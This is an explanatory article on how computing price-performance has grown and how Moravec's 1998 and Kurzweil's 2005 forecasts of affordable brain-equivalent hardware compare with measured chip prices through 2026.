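# How Kurzweil and Moravec projected compute price-performance, and how their projections held up

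## Computing power per dollar and its measured growth

Compute price-performance is the number of calculations per second that a given sum of money buys. It has grown by many orders of magnitude since the 1940s, and two well-known forecasts about machine intelligence depend on its continuing to grow. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec projected that a computer able to match the human brain would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. In 2005 the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil fitted a curve to a century of machines that shows growth speeding up every year. Checking either forecast requires a record of what computing has actually cost, and that record depends on which machines are included, what counts as a calculation and whose prices are used.

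### Units and scales

Moravec measured computers in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). An instruction is a single order to the processor, such as adding two numbers. The economist William Nordhaus gives a simplified formula in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007): MIPS = clock rate ÷ (cycles per instruction × 10^6). If a processor's clock ticks 100 million times a second and each instruction takes two ticks, the processor runs at 50 MIPS. Makers of graphics processors (GPUs) and AI chips instead quote floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. Kurzweil used calculations per second (cps), a unit loose enough to put a mechanical calculator and a GPU on one chart. There is no exact conversion between these units.

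Charts of price-performance nearly always use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step upward multiplies the value by ten. Exponential growth at a constant yearly rate g appears as a straight line, with a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g), or 1.7 years at 49% a year. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, the line bends upward, and the growth is double exponential. Economists often report growth rates as logarithms, but not always in the same base, so doubling times are safer to compare. A rate of "20% a year" means a doubling every 3.5 years in natural logarithms and every 1.5 years in base-10 logarithms.

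Some researchers use constant dollars, which adjust for general inflation, and others use prices at the time. Most use the manufacturer's stated peak speed, which real programs don't reach. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by the research group Epoch AI, gives typical ranges of 5% to 20% of peak for supercomputer work and 20% to 70% for training machine-learning models.

### One chip at four precisions

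Numerical precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number. The same chip can do more operations per second with fewer bits, and this effect can outweigh a decade of progress. One example is Nvidia's H100, the AI chip buyers spent the most on in 2023 and 2024. The speeds here come from Epoch AI's 2023 study, and the $26,000 price is Epoch AI's later estimate for 2025.

| Number format | Peak operations per second | Per $1,000 |
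|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | about 6.6 × 10^13 | 2.5 × 10^12 |
| 19-bit (Nvidia's TF32) | 4.95 × 10^14 | 1.9 × 10^13 |
| 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | 3.8 × 10^13 |
| 8-bit integers | 1.98 × 10^15 | 7.6 × 10^13 |

The H100 provides thirty times as much computing per dollar if you count 8-bit operations instead of 32-bit ones. The smaller numbers account for only part of this difference. The faster formats also run on dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which is the bulk of the arithmetic in AI. Low precision is good enough for a lot of AI work, but many scientific simulations still need 64 bits.

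### From hand arithmetic to 2006

Nordhaus compiled the longest record, which covers 253 devices from pencil and paper around 1850 to the personal computers of 2006. No single test runs on both an adding machine and a PC, so he combined several. He scored machines up to about 1944 on addition speed, later ones on a measure that also includes memory and input-output time, and modern ones on benchmark programs. One unit on the resulting index is the speed of a person calculating by hand. Nordhaus calls this unit "computations per second", but it differs from Kurzweil's cps, since by Nordhaus's rough conversion one FLOP/s equals 475 units. To calculate cost, he spread each machine's price over its hours of use, assuming a 10% real interest rate, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours a year, and added estimated operating costs.

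Chaining tests over eleven orders of magnitude could let errors pile up. As a check, a colleague of Nordhaus timed a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a 1.7 GHz Dell. Nordhaus then put the times into a formula of Moravec's, which rates a machine by the information it delivers per second:

computer power = [6 + log2(memory) + word length/2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

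The formula and the chained index gave similar estimates of the Dell's power, 4.7 × 10^11 and 4.1 × 10^11 times that of hand calculation. The data from before 1945 are much less reliable. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered the speed and price data reasonably reliable for only 12.

Between 1850 and 2006 the real price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Almost all of that came after a break in the trend around 1944, and the pace since then has been very uneven:

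| Period | Fall in real price per year (natural log, %) | Doubling time of price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61 | 1.1 years |

By Nordhaus's figures, computing per dollar rose about 1,700-fold from 1985 to 1995. A forecaster in 1985 who extended the previous decade's rate would have expected it to rise about ninefold. Nordhaus couldn't explain the slower growth before 1985.

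AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, reports in its survey *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) that much of the data in a 2001 version of Nordhaus's work came from Moravec's book *Mind Children*. The 2007 version relies mostly on army technical manuals and on lists by the researchers Kenneth Knight and John McCallum. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose results AI Impacts also reports, used McCallum's list in 2008 and found a tenfold gain in MIPS per dollar every 5.6 years, a doubling time of 1.7 years. For FLOP/s per dollar, they found a tenfold gain every 7.7 years, a doubling time of 2.3 years. So the long-run trend in MIPS doesn't depend on Moravec's data, but the growth rate varies considerably with the unit.

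### Reports of a slowdown

At AI Impacts, Grace (2017) found that the time it took computing to become ten times cheaper had risen from about four years to about twelve, which lengthens the doubling time for computing power per dollar from 1.2 years to 3.6. Grace used theoretical GPU speeds listed on Wikipedia and scores that the testing firm Passmark collects with its own benchmark. By the 2010s, many people forecasting AI had assumed that hardware would keep getting cheaper at the earlier pace.

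Grace acknowledged that the data were messy, with conflicting prices everywhere. Large errors in each point matter little on a chart that spans fifteen orders of magnitude, but they make a test of the last few years unreliable. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, the longer investigation behind Grace's post, makes the same point about accuracy. The slowdown appeared in both sources, which is some evidence for it, though a careful statistician wouldn't choose either source.

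In 2022, Epoch AI analyzed a much larger dataset of 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. It found that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72. The doubling time was shorter, at 2.07 years, for the 26 models that machine-learning researchers commonly used, but Epoch AI suspected that this was because researchers had moved to better GPUs over time. The GPUs with the best price-performance in each month improved more slowly, doubling every 2.95 years. That is slower than Nordhaus's rate for the 1990s but clearly faster than Grace's estimate.

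Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They matched scores from SPEC, an industry suite of benchmarks based on real applications, to the inflation-adjusted release prices of processor chips (CPUs). Converted from the paper's base-10 logarithmic rates, their results show CPU price-performance doubling about every 1.5 years in 2000–2005, every 3.4 years in 2005–2015 and every 21 years in 2015–2022. For GPUs, the doubling time rose from 2.1 years before 2015 to 3.7 years after.

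The 21-year doubling time is weak evidence that the trend has ended, because it depends heavily on one of the four benchmarks it averages. On that benchmark, the speed of a single floating-point task, computing became more expensive after 2015. The other three average to a doubling time of about 8 years, which is still very slow. The date of the slowdown is also uncertain. Coyle and Hampton put it in the mid-2010s, but they chose 2015 as a break point partly because it spaced the periods evenly, and their own rate of improvement for CPUs had already halved after 2005. That earlier drop has a well-known physical cause. Until about 2004, engineers could shrink transistors and fit more of them on a chip without raising its power use, but after that, heat limits stalled clock speeds.

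Coyle and Hampton used Epoch AI's data on 470 GPU models. Epoch AI fitted a constant growth rate to the data and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, while Coyle and Hampton allowed the rate to change and found that growth had slowed. Both analyses use 32-bit speed and leave out the matrix circuits that Nvidia began adding in 2017. Much of the improvement after 2015 was in those circuits.

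### AI chips from 2023 to 2026

The best source on current price-performance is Epoch AI's 2026 study of 24 AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025. Earlier studies gave every GPU equal weight, regardless of how many were sold. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total computing power of all the chips sold by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. It measured computing power in bit-operations per second, which is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores the same at 16 bits (990 trillion operations per second) as at 8 bits (1,980 trillion), so working with smaller numbers doesn't by itself raise a chip's score.

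On this measure, price-performance grew 49% a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave that rate on 5 November 2026. Growth was uneven. It ran at 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, and then price-performance roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. By the last quarter of 2025, two Blackwell products (the GB200 and GB300) accounted for about four-fifths of all spending. The H100's own price-performance improved by only about 25% in constant dollars over the three years. The 1.7-year doubling time therefore comes mainly from one change of generation, and data ending in mid-2024 would have suggested stagnation.

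Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers about 200 times the performance, which makes it 37 times more cost-effective. Over this longer period of roughly nine years, cost-effectiveness also doubled every 1.7 years, which makes the rate look less like a fluke, although the comparison uses two hand-picked chips.

The average dollar spent at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. Dividing by 8 and multiplying by 1,000 gives about **1.75 × 10^14 eight-bit operations per second per $1,000**. This is a peak rate, and the price covers the chip module but not the rest of the server. Training runs at 20% to 70% of peak, so $1,000 would buy between 3.5 × 10^13 and 1.2 × 10^14 eight-bit operations per second for that use. The $1,000 figure is only a unit of comparison, since a GB300 can't be bought in $1,000 portions.

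*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period but a narrower set of machines, 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs from 2007 to 2025. Performance per dollar grew 40.8% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, doubling every 2.0 years, and 31.3% a year for 32-bit arithmetic, doubling every 2.5 years. Recent chips can also skip some multiplications by zero, which doubles their peak speed on suitable data. Counting that feature raises the growth rates to 49.7% and 39.6%. The per-dollar results leave out about a third of the GPUs because launch prices were hard to find. Memory capacity per dollar grew far more slowly, at 9% a year.

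Memory prices have also started to rise. Nvidia's customers learned in August 2026 that systems shipping from early 2027 would cost over 15% more, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15% from early next year* that memory prices caused the increase. At 49% growth a year, a 15% price rise cancels about four months of progress.

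The shortage has affected renters more. In *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 정 (2026) used data from the trading platform Ornn to report that the hourly rate for an H100, a chip from 2022, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September 2026. Companies that couldn't get newer chips were bidding for old ones. Epoch AI's growth rate doesn't include these changes, because its sales data stop at the end of 2025.

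### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is about which chips to count. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, an essay that extends Kurzweil's chart to 2023, uses AMD's RX 7600 gaming card, which offered 21.4 trillion 32-bit operations per second for $269.99. That is 7.9 × 10^13 operations per second per $1,000, about thirty times what an H100 gives at the same precision. H100 buyers also pay for matrix circuits, fast memory, links between chips and Nvidia's margin. A series that switches from cheap consumer cards to datacenter chips will therefore understate progress, and the reverse switch will exaggerate it.

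The precision of the operations counted can change the measured growth rate as well as the level. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, is the claim that AI chips became 1,000 times faster in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that the comparison starts with 16-bit operations in 2016 and ends with 4-bit operations in 2024, with the zero-skipping feature switched on. The claim implies that raw speed grew 138% a year, compared with the 62% they find when they hold precision at 16 bits. Lowering precision can't keep adding speed for long, since there aren't many bits left to remove. When precision is the same, the studies' results can be close. For 32-bit performance per dollar, Del Sozzo and colleagues find growth of 31% a year and list Epoch AI's earlier estimate as 30%.

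The choice of prices also affects the estimates. Epoch AI's 2026 study uses sale prices for Nvidia's chips but procurement costs for Google's and Amazon's, because those companies mostly kept their chips for themselves and their cloud customers. This inflates the figure for Google's TPU v6e, which is 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, well over twice the market average. Del Sozzo and colleagues use launch prices without adjusting for inflation, which lowers their growth rates a little (Epoch AI's 49% would be 45% without the adjustment). Rental prices are uncertain even for one chip in one week. In mid-October 2026, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and $3.53 in advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

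Peak speed also does not reflect improvements in how well chips do a particular job. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The choice of years probably matters most for anyone extending a trend. Grace looked at a period of slow growth, and Epoch AI's latest study covers one flat period and one jump. For GPUs since the mid-2000s, a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years has the best support. The faster 1.7-year estimate may reflect a lasting acceleration, but its uncertainty interval reaches 2.3 years, so the data don't yet rule out the older pace.

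## Moravec's 1998 projection: a human-equivalent computer for $1,000 in the 2020s

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that home computers would match the brain's computing speed "before 2030". It is the best known of Hans Moravec's attempts to estimate how much computing a brain does and when that much would become affordable. He took up the question after finding, in the early 1970s, that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for three-dimensional computer vision. Many AI researchers then thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field only lacked theory, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

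### The target of 100 million MIPS

Moravec needed a piece of the nervous system whose job scientists understood and programs could already do. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibers carry its output to the brain. Each fiber covers one small patch of the image and signals edges or movement there, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to make one such detection, which gives:

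- **Retina:** 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS
- **Brain:** 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 (the brain's volume relative to the retina's) = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second

The second step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain, is shakier. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec scaled by weight. The brain weighs 1,500 grams and the retina's processing circuitry 0.02 grams, a ratio of 75,000, which he rounded up. In the 1980s he had scaled by the number of neurons and got a target ten times lower. Scaling by size gave a higher estimate because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

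He defended the switch in the *Peer Commentary* that the journal published with the paper. He argued that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so it should get the most computation out of each unit of volume. He accepted that the retina might do more or less computation per unit of volume than average brain tissue.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position. Multiplying these gives about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of his estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess, so the near-even match seemed to support the estimate. The support is weak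 because nobody had measured how efficiently a brain plays chess, and one-third or one-three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

Moravec also set a memory target. Most of the brain's memory seems to be in its synapses, the connections between neurons. He allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes (100 terabytes). That is one megabyte per MIPS, roughly the ratio in computers since the 1940s. At that ratio, a computer can scan its whole memory in about a second.

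### Why $1,000

Moravec estimated that the biggest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of human brainpower, and that those of 2008 would exceed it. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he didn't expect anyone to devote one to imitating a single person. He thought a humanlike machine would be worth building only once it was cheaper than a person, which he took to mean a computer costing around $1,000. The $1,000 limit applied to the computer in each robot. He expected manufacturers to train the programs centrally, perhaps on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful, and copy the results into every robot.

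The $1,000 threshold looks far too low. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace 2015) points out that a $1,000 human-equivalent computer working 40 hours a week for a few years costs about $0.16 an hour. Grace estimated that a computer able to replace a $50-an-hour worker for three years should be worth about $1 million if it works around the clock, or about $300,000 if it works 40 hours a week. Raising the threshold from $1,000 to $1 million makes the projected date ten doublings earlier, or a decade if computing power per dollar doubles every year.

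David Villa, one of the commentators in 1998, asked why someone shouldn't spend $20 million right away, if only to prove that human-level AI was possible. Moravec replied that a real project would cost hundreds of millions and that nobody in power saw enough at stake in AI. He was happy to keep working "patiently towards AI around 2020". His description of funders may have been fair in the 1990s, but their attitudes can change much faster than hardware prices.

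### From the trend to a date

Moravec plotted the MIPS per $1,000 of 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. The points curve upward on a logarithmic scale. He put the doubling time at two years in the decades after World War II, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. He thought the pace might increase again as ordinary transistors gave way to quantum interference devices, which switch by using the wave behavior of electrons, but these devices never replaced transistors.

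The projected date depends heavily on which doubling time continues. The 1998 paper says AI programs had 500 MIPS available that year, but it doesn't tie that figure to a price. According to the 1999 article, Apple's new iBook laptop cost $1,600 and ran at more than 500 MIPS, or about 310 MIPS per $1,000. Reaching a human-equivalent computer for $1,000 from there takes 18.3 doublings.

| Doubling time | Year in which $1,000 buys 100 million MIPS |
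|---|---|
| 12 months | 2018 |
| 18 months | 2027 |
| 24 months | 2036 |

To reach the target by the end of 2029, price-performance had to double every 20 months. Moravec's projection could therefore hold even if growth slowed considerably from the yearly doubling he described, but not if it returned to the postwar pace.

Moravec reused the article with new numbers nine years later, in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008). The laptop in this version is a $1,099 MacBook with about 10,000 MIPS, or 9,100 MIPS per $1,000. That is 29 times the iBook's figure, a doubling roughly every 21 months. His examples show that the yearly doubling had ended and general-purpose computers were slightly behind the pace needed for 2030.

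The 1999 version says that closing the remaining gap would take 30 or 40 years, and the 2008 version says "only about 20 or 30 years", so the expected dates hardly moved, from 2029–2039 to 2028–2038. Grace, however, read the 2008 version as a longer forecast than the original, apparently prompted by a slowdown in cost reductions since 1990. The remark about cost reductions refers to the computers that roboticists used, which got cheaper before 1990 while staying at about 1 MIPS, then got faster while staying at a similar price.

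If Moravec became more cautious, he did so between the 1998 paper and the 1999 article. In 1999 he described a millionfold gap, which would close in 20 years at one doubling a year, so 30 or 40 years implies a slower pace. He changed the requirements for simpler robots more than the date for human-level hardware. In both versions he predicted robots with lizardlike minds by 2010, but he raised the computing power they would need from 5,000 MIPS to 20,000.

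### How prices compare with the forecast

Makers rate graphics chips in FLOP/s, so checking the forecast requires a conversion. Grace took one from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, which relates the two measures in actual computers:

millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

By this formula, 100 million MIPS is about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The conversion is rough, so a stricter test would count each instruction as one floating-point operation and set the target at 10^14 FLOP/s.

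Moravec's projection implied that $1,000 would buy about 2.3 million MIPS in 2015, which converts to $1 per billion FLOP/s. Grace estimated the actual price at $3. At the projected rate of one doubling per year, hardware was about a year and a half behind, which is very close for a forecast made 17 years earlier.

The $270 RX 7600 graphics card of 2023 provides 7.9 × 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000, and Nvidia's $1,600 RTX 4090 provides 5.2 × 10^13. Both exceed the converted target but not the stricter one. But a card needs the rest of a computer to run, and a $1,000 home computer with one RX 7600 would have 2.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about 70% of the converted target. Adjusting for inflation helps Moravec's projection, since $1,000 in 1998 was worth nearly $2,000 in 2025 and would pay for a faster card.

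According to Epoch AI's data, AI chips sold at the end of 2025 delivered 1.75 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second per $1,000, which exceeds both targets. At 32 bits, an H100 delivers only about a twelfth of the lower target per $1,000.

Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, a blog post responding to the 2008 article, proposed including graphics chips when measuring computing power. A trillion operations per second then cost about $2,500, including the rest of the system. The post guessed that human-level thought needs 10 to 100 trillion operations per second and predicted that this would cost a few hundred dollars, or at most a few thousand, by 2020. At the RX 7600's price per trillion operations per second, the graphics cards alone would cost $130 to $1,300.

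### General-purpose speed and memory

Moravec might not have accepted a graphics card as evidence. His projection was for a universal computer, one that can be reprogrammed for any task, and he thought such a machine might need at least ten times the resources of a specialized one. He rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 MIPS for anything else. Graphics chips can run a wide range of programs, but they come near their rated speed only when a program performs the same operation on a lot of data at once.

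In the 1998 commentary, the engineer Dan Clemmensen questioned the assumption that the cheap machine had to be a general-purpose computer and proposed adding reprogrammable chips to a desktop. Moravec agreed that specialized hardware sometimes helped, and mentioned graphics hardware, but said that "even there the advantage may be fleeting". His example was modem chips, which software on ordinary processors was already replacing. Clemmensen answered that once software takes over a task, hardware designers find harder tasks for special chips. Clemmensen's view of graphics hardware has held up much better.

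Ordinary processors have fallen well short. Figures that AI Impacts reports for 2014 come to about 630,000 MIPS per $1,000, or 1/160 of the human-equivalent level. Price-performance had been improving tenfold every four years, which would have closed the gap by about 2023. Instead, Coyle and Hampton found that progress in processors slowed sharply. Even if price-performance had kept doubling every 3.4 years, the rate they measured for 2005–2015, $1,000 would buy only about 7 million MIPS in 2026, or 1/14 of the human-equivalent level. The real shortfall is probably larger.

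Graphics chips are the fairer test for the purpose Moravec had in mind, because most of the work in current AI is the kind of arithmetic they do well. But he stated his forecast in MIPS and measured it with general benchmarks, and by that standard $1,000 computers are still some way short of the target.

The memory target is much further away. An RX 7600 has 8 gigabytes, so $1,000 worth of these cards holds about 30 gigabytes, less than 1/3,000 of the target. If memory per dollar kept growing at 9% a year, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for datacenter GPUs, closing that gap would take over 90 years. Hard disks are far cheaper per byte, but reading through a large one takes hours, while Moravec's ratio of memory to speed implies that a computer can read through its memory in about a second. He had assumed that buyers would keep speed and memory in balance, as they always had, but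 graphics chips broke that pattern.

### Higher estimates of the brain

All of this assumes that a human-equivalent computer needs 100 million MIPS. In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat, highly optimized and fairly uniform, so it may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. He also wrote that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure was one or two orders of magnitude too small. But that multiple is smaller than Moravec's, so using it would lower the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS.

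Sandberg's other estimate poses more of a challenge to Moravec's figure. It treats the cortex as about 10^8 columns of neurons with 10^14 links between them. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction to process, the total is 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that counting signals is a poor way to measure computation because the end result is what matters.

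Moravec gave a similar answer to Paul Hughes, who thought that microtubules, which are structures inside neurons, might also compute and raise the total at least a hundredfold. The retina estimate starts from what the whole tissue achieves, so it would already include anything useful its cells do internally. This is the main strength of Moravec's method, but it only works if the retina does nothing besides detect edges and motion.

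In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Joe Carlsmith compared four methods of estimating the brain's computing power and consulted more than 30 experts. He thought 10^15 FLOP/s, 10 to 30 times Moravec's figure, was more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance on tasks.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates are far higher, at 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s for three levels of biological detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the years in which they expected $1 million to buy that much computing power. For the least detailed level, which models networks of spiking neurons, they expected this in 2019 on the price trend for supercomputers and in 2042 on the trend for ordinary computers. For the most detailed level, the years were 2044 and 2087, respectively.

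These estimates are for brain emulation, which Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) define as matching the brain's internal cause and effect at a chosen level of detail. Moravec estimated only the computing power an efficient program would need to get the same results. His target allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he said was probably too few to simulate one. The higher estimates become relevant if nobody can find the efficient programs and copying the biology is the only way.

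The choice of estimate matters far more than any dispute about prices, as the cost of each at the RX 7600's 2023 price shows:

| Estimate | Operations per second | Cost of enough cards |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, converted by Grace | 3 × 10^13 | $380 |
| Moravec, one-for-one | 10^14 | $1,300 |
| Carlsmith | 10^15 | $13,000 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | 10^16 | $130,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10^18 | $13 million |
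| Sandberg and Bostrom, most detailed | 10^25 | $130 trillion |

### Whether hardware sets the pace

Moravec believed that AI advanced about as fast as researchers got better computers. He argued that AI programs were stuck with about 1 MIPS of computing power from 1960 to 1990 because research groups bought ever cheaper machines. Once that power began to grow, programs started to read text, recognize speech and drive cars.

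The economist Robin Hanson objected that people already knew processing speed limited these fields. Many AI researchers had avoided them and worked on problems they thought were limited by how much knowledge a program contained. Hanson also asked whether Moravec would fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers, since this would increase the computing power available to each program.

Moravec replied with a simple model in which a thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each and computing power per dollar doubles every year. Each researcher reaches 100 million MIPS in year 20. If only ten researchers share the same total budget, each gets a supercomputer and reaches that level in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, conceding that hardware isn't the only limit.

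According to Grace's 2015 figures, hardware matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power cost about $3 an hour to run, well below most wages in rich countries. Human-level AI had not appeared by then, so either the brain does more computing than Moravec thought, or the software takes years longer to develop than the hardware.

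## Kurzweil's 2005 curve: growth that speeds up every year

Moravec's date depended on which doubling time would continue, but Ray Kurzweil thought the doubling time keeps shrinking. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gives two reasons for it. Engineers use each generation of technology to design the next, so each advance speeds up the one after it. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more money into it, which raises the growth rate further. Kurzweil applied the law to technology in general and to biological evolution, but computing was his main example.

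Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, and the trend curved upward on a logarithmic chart. He estimated that speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

Some of Kurzweil's data came from Moravec. The source lists for two charts in Kurzweil's 2005 book, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm* and *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, both cite Moravec's online table of computers and his book *Mind Children*. So the upward bend in Kurzweil's chart doesn't independently confirm the bend in Moravec's. Nordhaus's record relies mostly on other sources and is much less regular. In it, growth slows until the mid-1980s and then speeds up sharply.

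In a 1999 book, Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (cps) by 2019. This was his estimate for a human brain, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and it was 200 times Moravec's estimate. Six years after the deadline, the average AI chip still cost more than 100 times as much per cps as Kurzweil had forecast, even if 8-bit operations count as calculations.

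### The model behind the curve

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, derives the law from a few equations. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and each c is a constant. The simplest version is:

- V = c1 × W
- dW/dt = c2 × V

Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together these give ordinary exponential growth in knowledge, W = W0 × e^(c1c2t).

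The acceleration comes from N, the resources that people devote to computing. Kurzweil assumed that N grows exponentially too, and that knowledge grows in proportion to N × V:

- N = c3 × e^(c4t)
- dW/dt = c2 × N × V = c1c2c3 × e^(c4t) × W
- W = W0 × exp[(c1c2c3/c4) × e^(c4t)]

The last line has an exponential inside an exponential, so growth is double exponential.

This result assumes constant returns to knowledge, meaning that for a given level of resources, doubling computing power always doubles the rate of learning. Kurzweil considered this assumption conservative because innovations multiply each other's effects. For example, a better circuit design and a better algorithm each multiply speed by some factor, regardless of the other.

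But returns might diminish. Suppose that knowledge grows in proportion to N × V^a, where a is less than 1. Then, with k as a constant:

- dW/dt = k × e^(c4t) × W^a
- W^(1−a) = (1−a) × (k/c4) × e^(c4t) + a constant

In the long run, W grows in proportion to e^(c4t/(1−a)), which is plain exponential growth. If resources grow 10% a year and a is 0.75, the doubling time of computing power per dollar settles at about 1.8 years. If a is greater than 1, the equations give infinite knowledge at a finite date. Kurzweil considered equations of that kind and rejected them because matter and energy appear to be finite. Within this family of equations, lasting double exponential growth requires a to be exactly 1.

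Kurzweil also derived double exponential growth without assuming that resources rise, by adding a term W × ln W to the growth of knowledge. He justified this term only by analogy with the internet, whose value to each user he thought grows with the logarithm of its size.

Signs of diminishing returns appeared well before 2005. *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, by Ilkka Tuomi, quotes a 1979 article in which Intel co-founder Gordon Moore reported that the labor needed to design chips was growing exponentially. Moore calculated that with 10% wage inflation, the cost of that labor was doubling every two years.

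### The formula and its dates

Kurzweil's fit to the twentieth-century data, with S as cps per $1,000, is:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((Year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

In 1900 the exponent is 6.00 − 11.00 = −5, so $1,000 buys one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000 it is 20.40 − 11.00 = 9.40, so $1,000 buys 2.5 billion calculations per second. The growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 per century, so the doubling time halves about every 57 years.

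| Year | cps per $1,000 | Doubling time | Kurzweil's milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 years | |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years | |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years | |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 0.9 years | One human brain for $1,000 |
| 2037 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 0.8 years | One human brain for one cent |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 0.7 years | All human brains for $1,000 |

The milestones assume 10^16 cps per brain and 10 billion brains. Kurzweil thought 10^16 cps would be enough to reproduce the function of every brain region, and that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10^19. The formula reaches 10^19 in 2031, only eight years after the first milestone, which is why he thought errors in the brain estimate hardly mattered. In 2001 he had used the same formula and given the same dates for a brain of 2 × 10^16 cps. But the brain estimate matters a lot more if growth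 is slower. At the recent doubling time of 1.7 years, the same thousandfold increase takes 17 years.

The formula also doesn't follow from the model. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to the resources N, so a 3.4-fold rise in the growth rate between 1900 and 2000 implies that resources also rose only 3.4-fold, or 1.2% a year. Spending on computing surely grew much faster than that. Kurzweil expected it to rise from over $100 billion a year to $1 trillion by 2030, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the book's argument. In the model, that nearly tenfold increase would make the growth rate nearly ten times higher, but in the formula the rate rises by only about a third. Diminishing returns would explain why the growth in spending produced so little acceleration.

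### From cheap hardware to 2045

The book's main text gives different dates from the appendix. In the main text, $1,000 buys 10^17 cps in the early 2030s, a level the appendix's formula reaches around the start of 2026. But $1,000 then buys 10^26 cps by the mid-2040s, several years earlier than under the formula. For both main-text dates to hold, price-performance would have to double every five or six months between them.

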